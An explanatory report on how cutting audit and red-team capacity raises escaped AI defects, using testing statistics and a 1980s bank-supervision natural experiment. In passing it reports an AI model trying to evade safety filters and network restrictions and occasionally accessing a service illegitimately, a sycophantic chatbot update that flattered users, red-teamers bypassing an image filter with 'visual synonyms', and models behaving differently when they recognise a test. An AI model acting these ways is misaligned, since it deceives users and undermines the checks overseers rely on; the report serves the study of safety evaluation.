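# How cuts to external audit and red-team capacity affect AI safety

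## What do audits and red teams do, and what counts as a cut?

An external audit is a check of an organisation's claims and practices by people outside it. A red team is a group of testers who look for failures by acting like an adversary or a careless user. Companies that build large AI models use both, along with extensive routine testing, to find harmful behaviour before the public encounters it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a September 2026 report, there are a few dozen outside evaluation organisations worldwide, and no law requires developers to bring in outside evaluators. A developer can therefore expand or reduce outside checking largely as it chooses.

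Cutting the people, time, money or access available for checking should let more faults through. Banks, factories and aircraft makers have decades of relevant experience, but AI developers have very little, and there appears to be no controlled study of such a cut at any AI developer. Claims about AI therefore rest mostly on single cases or on analogies with older industries. These analogies are useful only if the terms mean the same thing in AI as in those industries.

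### Testing, inspection, audit, red-teaming

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing according to a procedure. ISO's everyday example is a blood test. An AI example is the Virology Capabilities Test from the nonprofit SecureBio, one of the outside evaluations in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

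In an inspection, someone entitled to look for faults examines a site, product or process. A health officer inspecting a restaurant kitchen, for example, relies partly on detailed rules and partly on professional judgement. The nearest AI equivalent is the European Union's power to examine models under its AI Act. The Act mentions access through APIs (the interfaces by which software sends requests to a model) and source code. A draft of more detailed rules, on which the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented, adds the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the developer's own staff have.

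An audit compares claims and practices with a stated standard, using evidence that the auditor gathers or verifies. For example, an accountant auditing a company confirms its cash balance with the bank instead of copying it from the ledger. OpenAI commissioned a similar but narrower review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Its staff had retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors then spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

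That exercise covered one claim about one model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They set out four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They write that the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

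Red teams have more freedom than auditors. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *red team* as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation so that the defenders can improve. For example, a firm might pay a stranger to try to talk his way past its reception desk. The practice began in the military and spread to cybersecurity and business before it reached AI (*Organization Matters*, 2025). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how testers got round the block on sexually explicit pictures in the image generator DALL-E. They used "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

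Any of this work can be internal, done by the developer's own staff, or external, done by outsiders. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, in-house, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, carried out external tests of the model's hacking abilities and behaviour.

Whether a tester counts as internal or external depends more on who controls the work than on who employs the tester. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, testing by a consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control still counts as the maker checking itself. Many AI testing arrangements fall in between. For instance, OpenAI's third-party evaluators choose their own methods, but OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about unreleased models. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access like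 that of its staff, are newer. NPR dates the first such partnership, between Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, to September 2026.

Developers bring in outside evaluators for different reasons, so what they lose by dropping them also differs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body whose members are AI developers, lists three reasons: confirming the company's own results, trying methods the company has not used, and adding expertise or staff when testing is busiest. A developer that ends a contract of the last kind loses testing capacity, just as it would by dismissing its own staff.

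### How a model reaches its users

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response receives a score, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more responses like those that scored well. Engineers save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

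Internal testers start on checkpoints saved during training. Anthropic evaluates several of these, then bases its final judgement on the release candidate and the trend across the earlier checkpoints. Some external testers also get early access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given third-party assessors early checkpoints of its 2025 model o3, as well as the final launch candidates.

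Ahmad and colleagues describe the drawbacks of early access. Testing a checkpoint without safeguards can reveal the model's underlying risks early. But such a checkpoint generally does not show the full extent of what the model can do, and the findings may be obsolete by the time the developer has finished training and added protections. Testing the finished product gives the most accurate picture of what users will face, though there may be little time left to change it. Testing after release captures every layer of protection, but the public is already using the model.

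A company's own staff usually use a model before customers do. A powerful model can cause harm at this stage too, so some developers now check it before internal use begins. For GPT-6 Astra, which reached its first customers in September 2026, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, followed by monitoring of the model's full reasoning and actions. Similar monitoring at Anthropic found Opus 5 occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

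Checking is heaviest just before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the steps for its ChatGPT models at that time, in order: automated tests of ability and behaviour, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety evaluations, internal and external red-teaming if the model is especially capable or the product carries new risks, and a trial with a small number of users. The time third-party evaluators have with a model before launch, called the evaluation window, is often short. Governments may also review the model. OpenAI submitted Astra for US government review under a voluntary arrangement whose details neither side has made public, and Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI declined to explain how the process worked.

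At release, the developer normally publishes a system card, the document that reports the tests. It can also stagger access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to give a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities before other defenders. Updates after release can introduce new problems. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, had five major updates in its first year, each with new post-training. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

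### Where the safety comes from

A defect is a property of a product or process that can cause harm. In an AI model, it is usually a harmful behaviour that appears under some conditions. Checking reduces the harm in three ways, the most visible being that testers find the defect and the developer fixes it. Besides the DALL-E case, Brundage and colleagues point to safety problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and that developers then addressed. These cases establish that outside testers find real faults, but we can't infer from them how many more faults would have escaped with half the testers.

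Checking also deters carelessness, because people who expect an examiner take more care, even on days when no examiner comes. For AI, this is so far an argument from analogy. Brundage and colleagues write only that the prospect of independent review "may encourage" developers to build stronger protections earlier.

Audits and red teams also teach developers what to test for in later models. Testers found that GPT-4o's speech feature sometimes imitated the user's own voice, so developers of later voice models could look for that kind of failure from the start. Ahmad and colleagues describe how red-team findings become automated tests that the developer can rerun on later models. An auditor who works with several companies can also carry lessons between them, if confidentiality terms allow it.

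A line of arithmetic ties the three together:

**escaped defects = defects introduced × (1 − share found and fixed)**

An escaped defect is one still present when the product goes into use. The equation is true by definition, so evidence is needed only for how far a cut moves each term. Deterrence and learning lower the number of defects introduced. Detection raises the share found and fixed, which equals the share that testers find multiplied by the share of those that the developer fixes.

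Suppose developers introduce 100 defects, testers find 80% of them, and engineers fix 90% of what the testers report. The engineers remove 72 defects and 28 escape. If a cut lowers the share found to 60%, engineers remove 54 and 46 escape. If developers also grow careless because they no longer expect a serious check, and introduce 120 defects, about 55 escape, nearly double the original number. These figures are invented, but losses multiply in the same way with other figures. A small decline also has a larger proportional effect when the checkers are good. A team that slips from removing 95% of defects to removing 90% doubles the number that escape.

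The equation wrongly treats all defects as equal. Defects in language models are also hard to count, since one bad tendency can show up in thousands of different conversations. The equation is still useful for distinguishing the terms.

It also shows that if engineers fix none of what testers report, every defect escapes, however good the testers are. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 came close to this. The model became sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. Some expert testers had said beforehand that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated tests and the user trial looked good. OpenAI launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days. Detection was weak too, because the testers had not named sycophancy and no test in the release process measured it. But OpenAI might well have made the same decision even if more testers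 had reported the same vague unease.

### Four forms of cut

Testing capacity is the people, time, computing power, access and authority available to find faults. Testing load is how much needs checking, which depends on the number of releases and the range of a model's abilities and uses. A cut is a fall in capacity relative to load, and it can take four forms.

- **Fewer people or less money.** The developer dismisses testers, leaves posts empty, or stops paying for outside work or the computing power it needs. This is the easiest form to see from outside, since budgets and headcounts sometimes become public.

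- **Less time per product.** The team stays the same size but the evaluation window shrinks. Testers usually respond by checking less, as SecureBio did with Astra when it narrowed the scope of its assessment.

- **Less access or authority.** Evaluators may lose sight of a model's written reasoning, for example, and OpenAI itself notes that some deception might be discernible only there. Authority can go just as quietly. In 2025 OpenAI used some of its safety tests to block launches, while its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress. Moving a test from the blocking group to the tracking group would be a cut, even if the same people went on running it every week.

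- **The same capacity against a growing load.** Nobody leaves and no budget falls, yet each product gets less attention.

The last form of cut is the easiest to miss. Suppose a team has 48 working weeks a year to check six releases, or eight weeks per release. Each release contains 20 new defects, and in eight weeks the team gets 75% of them fixed. Five escape per release, or 30 a year. If the company doubles its releases to twelve, the team has only four weeks for each. Even if it still got 75% fixed, 60 defects would escape a year, because there are twice as many to catch. If the shorter time lowers the share to 60%, eight escape per release, or 96 a year, more than three times the original number. How much the share actually falls when the team has less time would have to be measured.

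More releases don't always mean more to check, though. If the company had split the same work into twelve smaller pieces with ten defects each, the team would have half as much to check in half the time, and the yearly total might stay at 30. Leaving out a test is not always a cut either. Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies for models that do not push the limits of capability, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. Whether this is sensible or a cut depends on whether the developer has correctly judged how much there is to check, and it makes that judgement without the results of the skipped tests, which could have corrected it.

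## How does the number of missed defects depend on testing effort?

Halving testing time does not usually halve the number of defects found, because some defects appear within hours and others would stay hidden for years. The harm from a cut depends on which defects the lost hours would have exposed. Statisticians and software engineers have worked out much of the math, and the simplest case is a test that finds nothing.

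### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a fixed fraction p of its uses, and testers try it n times on inputs drawn at random from real use. Each trial is clean with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, the testers can rule out any failure rate high enough to have made that run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves

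**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

After 3,000 trials with no harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.1%. If the public uses the model 10 million times a day, this result is compatible with up to 10,000 harmful answers a day. With half as many trials, the limit doubles to 20,000. Testers would need 30 million clean trials to bring it down to one a day.

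The bound reflects what the testers know, and the true rate may be far lower. Halving the trials would double the bound even for a perfectly safe model. So this kind of cut always reduces the developer's assurance, but it makes the product more dangerous only if the missing trials would have revealed a failure and the developer would have acted on it.

### Easy and hard defects

To estimate how many defects testers miss, suppose they come across a given defect at a steady rate of λ per week. The chance that it is still undiscovered after t weeks is then e^(−λt). A defect with a rate of 0.5 per week takes two weeks to find on average and has a 61% chance of still being undiscovered after the first week.

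Take an invented product with 40 easy defects (λ = 0.5 a week) and 10 hard ones (λ = 0.05 a week). The formula gives these expected numbers of missed defects:

| Weeks of testing | Easy defects missed | Hard defects missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 | 9.5 | 33.8 |
| 2 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 23.8 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

A developer that cuts testing from four weeks to one misses about 34 defects instead of 14. Nearly all the additional missed defects are easy to find. The number of hard defects missed rises only from 8.2 to 9.5, because even four weeks of testing is too short to find most of them.

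More generally, the additional defects missed after a cut are mostly those of middling difficulty for the test. If a defect has a chance x of being missed in half the planned testing time, its chance of being missed in the full time is x², so halving the time raises that chance by x − x². The increase is largest when x is one half, where the full test catches the defect 75% of the time and the shortened test 50%. Halving the time makes little difference to defects that appear within an hour, which even the shortened test catches, or to those that would take decades to appear, which even the full test misses. The "easy" defects in the table are of middling difficulty because one week of testing often misses them and four weeks usually finds them.

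These defects also cause frequent failures. If users encounter defects at the same rates as testers, the product with four weeks of testing fails about 3 times in a comparable week of use, and the product with one week of testing fails almost 13 times. Failures therefore increase fourfold, more than the two-and-a-half-fold increase in defects. The hard defects contribute little to either figure, but they could still matter most if one is catastrophic.

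Real software fits the model fairly well. *Software reliability* reports an experiment that ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The times between failures were very nearly exponential, as a constant failure rate implies. The failure rates of individual errors varied widely.

Data on large IBM systems that E. N. Adams published in 1984 showed how widely faults vary in how often they cause errors. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester running one copy for a month would have roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of seeing any given one of these faults. If 10,000 customers ran the software around the clock, the same fault would cause an error about twice a year among them. Adams could estimate these rates because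 IBM charged customers by machine use and so recorded it. Derek Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?* that most data on software faults lack a record of use.

Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each further week of testing improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. After 6,380 units of running time, the expected time to the next failure was 289 units. It took 74,364 units of running time to raise that to 1,054, so almost twelve times as much testing made the software less than four times as reliable. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini write that some large systems reach a point where another fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

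### Failures too rare to test for

For the most dangerous systems, the required failure rates are so low that no realistic test could confirm them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for aircraft control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would fail about once in 10 billion hours. On average, it would take over a million years to see a single failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

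Butler and Finelli used experimental data from six programs to test whether engineers could extrapolate reliability from the faults they had already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.26% between the first repair and the third, then only to 0.08% by the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

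Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no view either way, a system that has run for time t₀ without failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand. Other evidence, such as the development method's record, also gives limited assurance. By their formula, a method that has succeeded all n times has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again, so after eight good releases in a row, there is still a 10% chance that the ninth falls short.

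Both papers concern flight computers and similar systems, where each copy under test is expensive. Running many copies of a language model is much easier, so testing takes less time. But someone or something must still judge whether each answer is harmful. Butler and Finelli make the same point about judging whether a program's output is correct.

If testing can't establish that a failure is rare enough, engineers can try to make the failure less harmful. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to get the rest of their safety from separate protective systems. The last few weeks of testing may never find the rarest defects, which need some other protection however long testing lasts, but they could still catch many moderately rare ones. This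 weakens the argument that those weeks can be cut because they would never have found the worst defects.

### What a second tester adds

Suppose a product has 100 defects and each of two testers finds 80 of them. If their misses are independent, both miss a given defect with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the second tester cuts the number of missed defects from 20 to 4. If they miss exactly the same defects, the second tester finds nothing new and the number stays at 20.

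Two testers who work independently can still miss the same defects, because some defects are harder for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 defects, and each tester finds 95% of the 80 easy ones and 20% of the 20 hard ones. Each tester finds 80 defects on average, but both miss about 0.2 of the easy defects and 12.8 of the hard ones. Together they miss 13, compared with 4 if all the defects were equally hard to find. In general, the share that both miss is the square of the average chance of a miss plus the variance of that chance across defects, which here is 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

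The best-known evidence comes from people writing programs, so it applies to testers only by analogy. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 separate versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because different teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are difficult for any team. In a later review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini nevertheless find clear evidence that separate versions give some gain in reliability over a single version.

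An outside evaluator's value depends on how its methods differ from the developer's. Dropping an evaluator that reruns the developer's tests may lead to few additional missed defects, but it removes a check on whether the developer reported those tests honestly. An evaluator that looks for failures the internal team rarely considers is harder to replace, even if it finds fewer defects in total.

### When to stop

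All testing has to end at some point, and in 1988 the statisticians S. R. Dalal and C. L. Mallows worked out when it should end if the aim is to minimise cost. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note on their paper of the same name, gives the rule for the simplest case. Let f be the cost of another day of testing, including the cost of delaying the release. Let c be the extra cost of fixing a bug after release instead of before, μ the daily rate at which testers find each bug, and k the number found after t days. Testing should stop as soon as

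**(f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ ≥ k**

If testers have found k bugs by day t, the exponential model implies that about k/(e^(μt) − 1) remain. Another day of testing would find a fraction μ of those, and each bug found early saves c. Testing stops being worthwhile when the expected saving from another day falls to f, the cost of that day, which happens when about f/(cμ) bugs remain.

The note simulates a product with 1,250 bugs, each with about a 2% chance of being found per day of testing. If a day of testing costs five times the extra cost of fixing a bug late, the rule ends testing on day 82, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left. If the two costs are equal, testing continues until only about 52 bugs remain, which takes roughly twice as long.

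The rule can also justify a cut in testing. If a rival's launch doubles the cost of each day's delay, it becomes worth leaving twice as many bugs in the product. Much depends on which costs c includes. In *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990), Dalal and Mallows mention customer dissatisfaction and the expense of later fixes as costs of releasing. A developer that counted only those would leave out harm to people who are not its customers, and would stop testing too early from the public's point of view.

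A later rule, from Dalal and Mallows's *Buying with Exact Confidence*, does not use costs. The tester chooses a number of faults and a level of confidence, then keeps testing until they can claim, at that confidence, that no more than that many faults remain. This rule suits a safety target better, but it requires testers to know how discovery times are distributed. Dalal and Mallows think testers typically do know this, because organisations test continually. That assumption is harder to defend for a model with abilities that nobody has tested before.

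### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three does not account for near misses. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, a tester who asks once will probably record a clean result, the same as for a model that always refuses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how likely each query is to produce the harmful behaviour. They can send the same query many times or, with less computation, use the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

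Most of the danger in wide use comes from the few worst queries, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. Jones and colleagues found that −log p, where p is the success rate of the worst query, shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. They fit this relationship to the ten most dangerous queries in a small test and extrapolated to larger numbers of queries.

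Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds one time in a million (10^−6) and the worst of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will succeed about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. These numbers are invented, but they show how a test with no visible failures can still provide evidence of risk at larger scale.

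To check the method, the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples as the test and larger ones as a stand-in for public use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of model and sample size they tried, 72% were. The dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, which happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method fitted to all the queries.

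A factor of ten is a wide margin: a forecast of one in 1,000 could mean one in 100. Forecasts were also more accurate with larger test sets, so a developer that cut its testing and relied on forecasts instead would get worse forecasts. Most of these experiments counted only one fixed sentence of instructions as "harm". In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the method was correct 75% of the time in predicting when the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The researchers compared forecasts with samples at most a thousand times larger than the test, while deployed models handle billions of queries a day.

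### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The rule of three applies only to independent trials, and test prompts for a language model are often variants of one another. Suppose 3,000 prompts consist of 100 basic requests, each worded 30 ways, and the model treats all the wordings of a request alike. The testers have then run only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%. Machine-generated prompts can easily have this problem. Grading errors also raise the bound, which doubles if graders overlook half of the harmful answers.

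The trials must also be run on the released model, not an early checkpoint. Similarly, the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to be confident that a repair has introduced no new fault is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

Representative inputs are even harder to get. Software that is reliable at one site can be unreliable at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in a different one. Chatbot users keep finding new uses for the software. Attackers look for whatever works, as the DALL-E testers did with their visual synonyms, and once an attacker publishes a successful method, thousands of others can copy it. The failure rate can then jump overnight with no change to the model. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts in the kinds of queries people send, or attackers who adapt to the model's answers. A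 model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Red teams deliberately choose unrepresentative inputs, and usually find failures much faster than random trials would. But the rule of three doesn't apply to such inputs, so it can't be used to derive a failure rate from red-team results. If ten experts spend a week trying to break a safeguard and fail, the safeguard is probably hard to break, but nobody can tell from this how many of the next 10 million uses will get past it. Jones and colleagues add that deliberate searches can find behaviour too rare to occur in practice, and can miss real dangers by looking in the wrong place. A developer that replaced its red team with 30,000 more random prompts would get a tighter bound on the rate of ordinary failures but learn little about what a determined attacker could do.

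## What happened when inspectors were withdrawn?

Regulators learn about many violations from their own inspectors, so when they cut inspections, they also know less about the effects of the cut. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections found 12,170 safety violations at power plants between fiscal years 1981 and 1986. Half as many inspectors would probably have found fewer, even if the plants had been less safe. An AI developer has the same problem if it shrinks its red team and then judges the effect by the number of harmful behaviours the team reports.

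### Separating violations from detection

The number of violations on record depends on two things:

**recorded violations = actual violations × share detected**

Suppose power plants commit 1,000 violations a year and inspectors detect 60% of them, so the regulator records 600. The regulator then halves its inspections, and the share detected falls to 30%. The plants take less care, and violations rise to 1,300, of which the regulator records 390. Recorded violations have fallen by 35% even though actual violations have risen by 30%, and the number undetected has risen from 400 to 910.

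The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed detection-controlled estimation to tell the two apart. He applied it to more than 1,000 nuclear inspections in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) and explained the method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990).

The method uses one equation to estimate the probability U that a plant commits a violation, from facts about the plant, and another to estimate the probability W that an inspector detects an existing violation, from facts about the inspector and the visit. An inspector reports a violation only if it exists and is detected, so the probability of a report is UW. A clean report has probability 1 − UW, because it can come from a compliant plant or from a missed violation. The statistician then chooses the coefficients for both equations that make the actual pattern of reports most likely. Feinstein also allowed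 for violations that persist from one inspection to the next, since a fault found this year may be several years old.

Suppose experienced inspectors report three violations per visit and new inspectors report one, and the regulator assigns them to plants at random. The two groups see similar plants, so the experienced inspectors must be detecting three times as large a share of the violations. But the total number of violations can't be determined from the reports alone. The reports are equally consistent with four violations per plant, of which the two groups detect 75% and 25%, and with five, of which they detect 60% and 20%. To choose between these, the statistician has to assume a particular mathematical form for each equation or find evidence from outside the inspections. Estimates of the total number of violations are therefore less reliable than comparisons between inspectors.

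It is better to measure an outcome that someone other than the inspectors records, such as accidents or insurance claims. Banks are well suited to this because they file regular accounts whether or not an examiner visits, and the deposit insurer records the cost of each failure.

### From Little Rock to Dallas

The best natural experiment on withdrawing inspectors comes from the 1980s, among American savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for homes. (A natural experiment is an event that changes one group's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the outcome, so comparing that group with others shows the effect of the change.) *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by the Federal Reserve Board economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, studies the episode. Their 2017 and 2018 drafts were titled *The Effect of Bank Supervision on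 Risk Taking*.

Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised the savings banks. Examiners employed by the national board in Washington checked the books for technical compliance but had no authority to question what a loan was worth. Supervisors employed by the regional banks had more freedom. They visited the savings banks, judged the quality of the loans and the managers, and pressed boards of directors to correct problems.

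The Ninth District covered Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas, and had its office in Little Rock. Texans had campaigned since the 1950s to move it to Dallas, and in 1983 the national board agreed, citing the city's air links. The office moved a few months later, in September. The relocation packages were meagre, and 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, including its chief. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerical or junior staff, and only two, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, were field supervisors. They divided the district along the Red River and had almost 500 savings banks to watch, though regulators later in the decade considered three per supervisor a normal maximum.

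Nobody had planned to lose the supervisors, though the president of the regional bank had warned before the move that their skills were hard to find in any job market. A federal order to reduce staff then slowed the hiring of replacements. Examiners did not leave in such large numbers, but examinations per savings bank fell by 28% in the year after the move, and many of the remaining examinations lasted part of a day instead of several days. In fiscal 1984, 43% of the district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share. Supervision stayed weak until early 1986, when ten of the other regional banks lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week round of examinations.

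The Ninth District's federally chartered savings banks, about 170 in all, had to meet the same capital requirements and lending limits as those elsewhere. The episode therefore shows what happened when most of the people checking compliance left but the rules did not change.

### More risk, faster growth

Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 allowed savings banks to invest in more than home loans. Kandrac and Schlusche tracked three of the riskier investments: loans on commercial property, loans for land and construction, and stakes in subsidiaries that could enter businesses closed to the savings banks. At the end of 1982, these made up 9.8% of assets at the average federally chartered savings bank in the Ninth District and 7.3% elsewhere.

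To measure the move's effect, Kandrac and Schlusche took the change in this share in the Ninth District and subtracted the change in other districts. This removes any lasting difference between the regions and any trend common to both. The two groups had moved in parallel before the office relocated. Afterwards, the share rose about 5 percentage points more in the Ninth District, on average over the period to mid-1985. Adjusting for local economies and bank characteristics lowers the estimate to between 3.3 and 3.6 points. The gap peaked at more than 7 points by the end of 1985, about twice the adjusted average. The introduction to the 2018 draft and Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) both use this peak figure.

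The Ninth District's savings banks also grew 15% to 21% more than the others in the two years or so after the move, Kandrac and Schlusche report in the 2018 draft. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer have to, rose slightly relative to that of savings banks elsewhere. But the rise came from accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, and without those items capital fell by about one percentage point of assets. By the mid-1980s, savings banks' capital nationwide averaged less than 1% of assets on a strict measure, so small losses on the new loans could have bankrupted many of them.

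This evidence is mostly about deterrence. The savings banks took risks that they apparently would not have taken with supervisors watching. In the earlier equation for escaped defects, those risks correspond to the number of defects introduced.

### Could something else explain it?

Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil, and a property boom in Texas could have encouraged risky lending with or without supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche therefore repeated the calculation with several comparison groups. Each range below covers four versions of a calculation, with different adjustments for local economies and bank characteristics.

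| Comparison | Extra rise in risky investments, in percentage points of assets |
|---|---|
| Ninth District against all other districts | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| Ninth District against the neighbouring Atlanta district | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| Ninth District against similar savings banks elsewhere, matched one to one | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Ninth District against five other oil-producing states | 2.9 to 4.1 |
| Arkansas against Missouri | 4.7 to 9.1 |
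| Texas against the rest of the Ninth District | −1.8 to 1.1 |

Arkansas and Missouri are the most informative pair because they are neighbours of similar size and neither relied much on oil, but only Arkansas lost its supervisors. The last row tests whether a Texan boom caused the increase. If it had, Texan savings banks should have stood out from the rest of the district, and they did not.

Commercial banks in the Ninth District provide another check, because they faced the same local economy and could make the same kinds of loans but had a different supervisor, which had not moved. Kandrac and Schlusche selected commercial banks that resembled the savings banks and found no statistically clear rise in risky lending. They describe the estimates as three orders of magnitude smaller than those for savings banks. However, the margins of error in their tables are smaller by a similar factor,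 so the two sets of figures may be in different units. If so, the commercial banks' rise was still at most 0.4 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the effect on savings banks.

In his 2018 conference comments on *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, finance scholar Asaf Manela called the evidence on risk-taking convincing but worried that so large a region could have had economic shocks of its own. He suggested state-chartered savings banks as a better control group. That would not work well, because the regional bank supervised most of those too, so they had lost the same inspectors. His other suggestion, comparing institutions within one metropolitan area or close to a district border, would be a stronger test.

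Manela also asked whether the effect was limited to crises. Managers of a nearly bankrupt bank may gamble because they have little left to lose, so supervisors could matter much more in bad times than in good ones. Kandrac and Schlusche found that savings banks with more capital increased their risk as much as those with less, which counts against this explanation. But the whole industry was short of capital, so we can't tell from this test how healthy firms would have behaved.

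The increase stopped when the visiting staff arrived in early 1986, as one would expect if the loss of supervision had caused it, although the collapse in oil prices that winter would also have discouraged property lending in much of the district. According to Senate testimony cited in the 2018 draft, the number of examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 figure, and many savings banks had their first comprehensive examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76% from the previous year, and staff made over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice. The extra risk had built up over the two years before 1986, but someone judging the district by its enforcement figures would have thought that conditions deteriorated that year.

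### Failures and their cost

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the withdrawal led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars. This estimate is much less secure than the evidence on lending, and they call part of the calculation naive. They measured how strongly risky investments and low-quality capital predicted failure at savings banks outside the Ninth District, then applied those relationships to the extra risk inside it. This implied 30% higher odds of failure, which adds about 5 percentage points to the 26% failure rate seen elsewhere.

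Twenty-four is about 5% of all the savings banks in the district, so the estimate seems to include state-chartered banks, although the study of lending covered only the roughly 170 federally chartered ones. The cost figure also assumes that each additional failure cost as much as the district's average failure.

The evidence that failures in the Ninth District were costly is firmer. Between 1983 and 1990, they cost the insurer 81% of the failed institutions' assets, compared with 36% in the next most expensive district. Commercial banks had kept their supervisors, and the cost of their failures in the same region ranked only seventh of twelve. After adjustments for local conditions and the state of each savings bank a year before it failed, failures in the Ninth District still cost about 30 percentage points more of assets than those elsewhere.

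This was partly because regulators had let failing savings banks in the Ninth District stay open longer while losses mounted. The odds that these banks were already below the minimum capital requirement a year before failing were about three times as high as for savings banks that failed elsewhere. Buyers of the failed banks also took over a smaller share of the assets, which left more bad loans with the insurer.

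Manela's sharpest criticism is that these results lack the before-and-after comparison that makes the lending evidence persuasive. Kandrac and Schlusche could not make one because too few savings banks had failed before 1983. Some other feature of the district could therefore account for part of the extra cost, though the commercial banks' ordinary record makes a purely regional explanation less likely.

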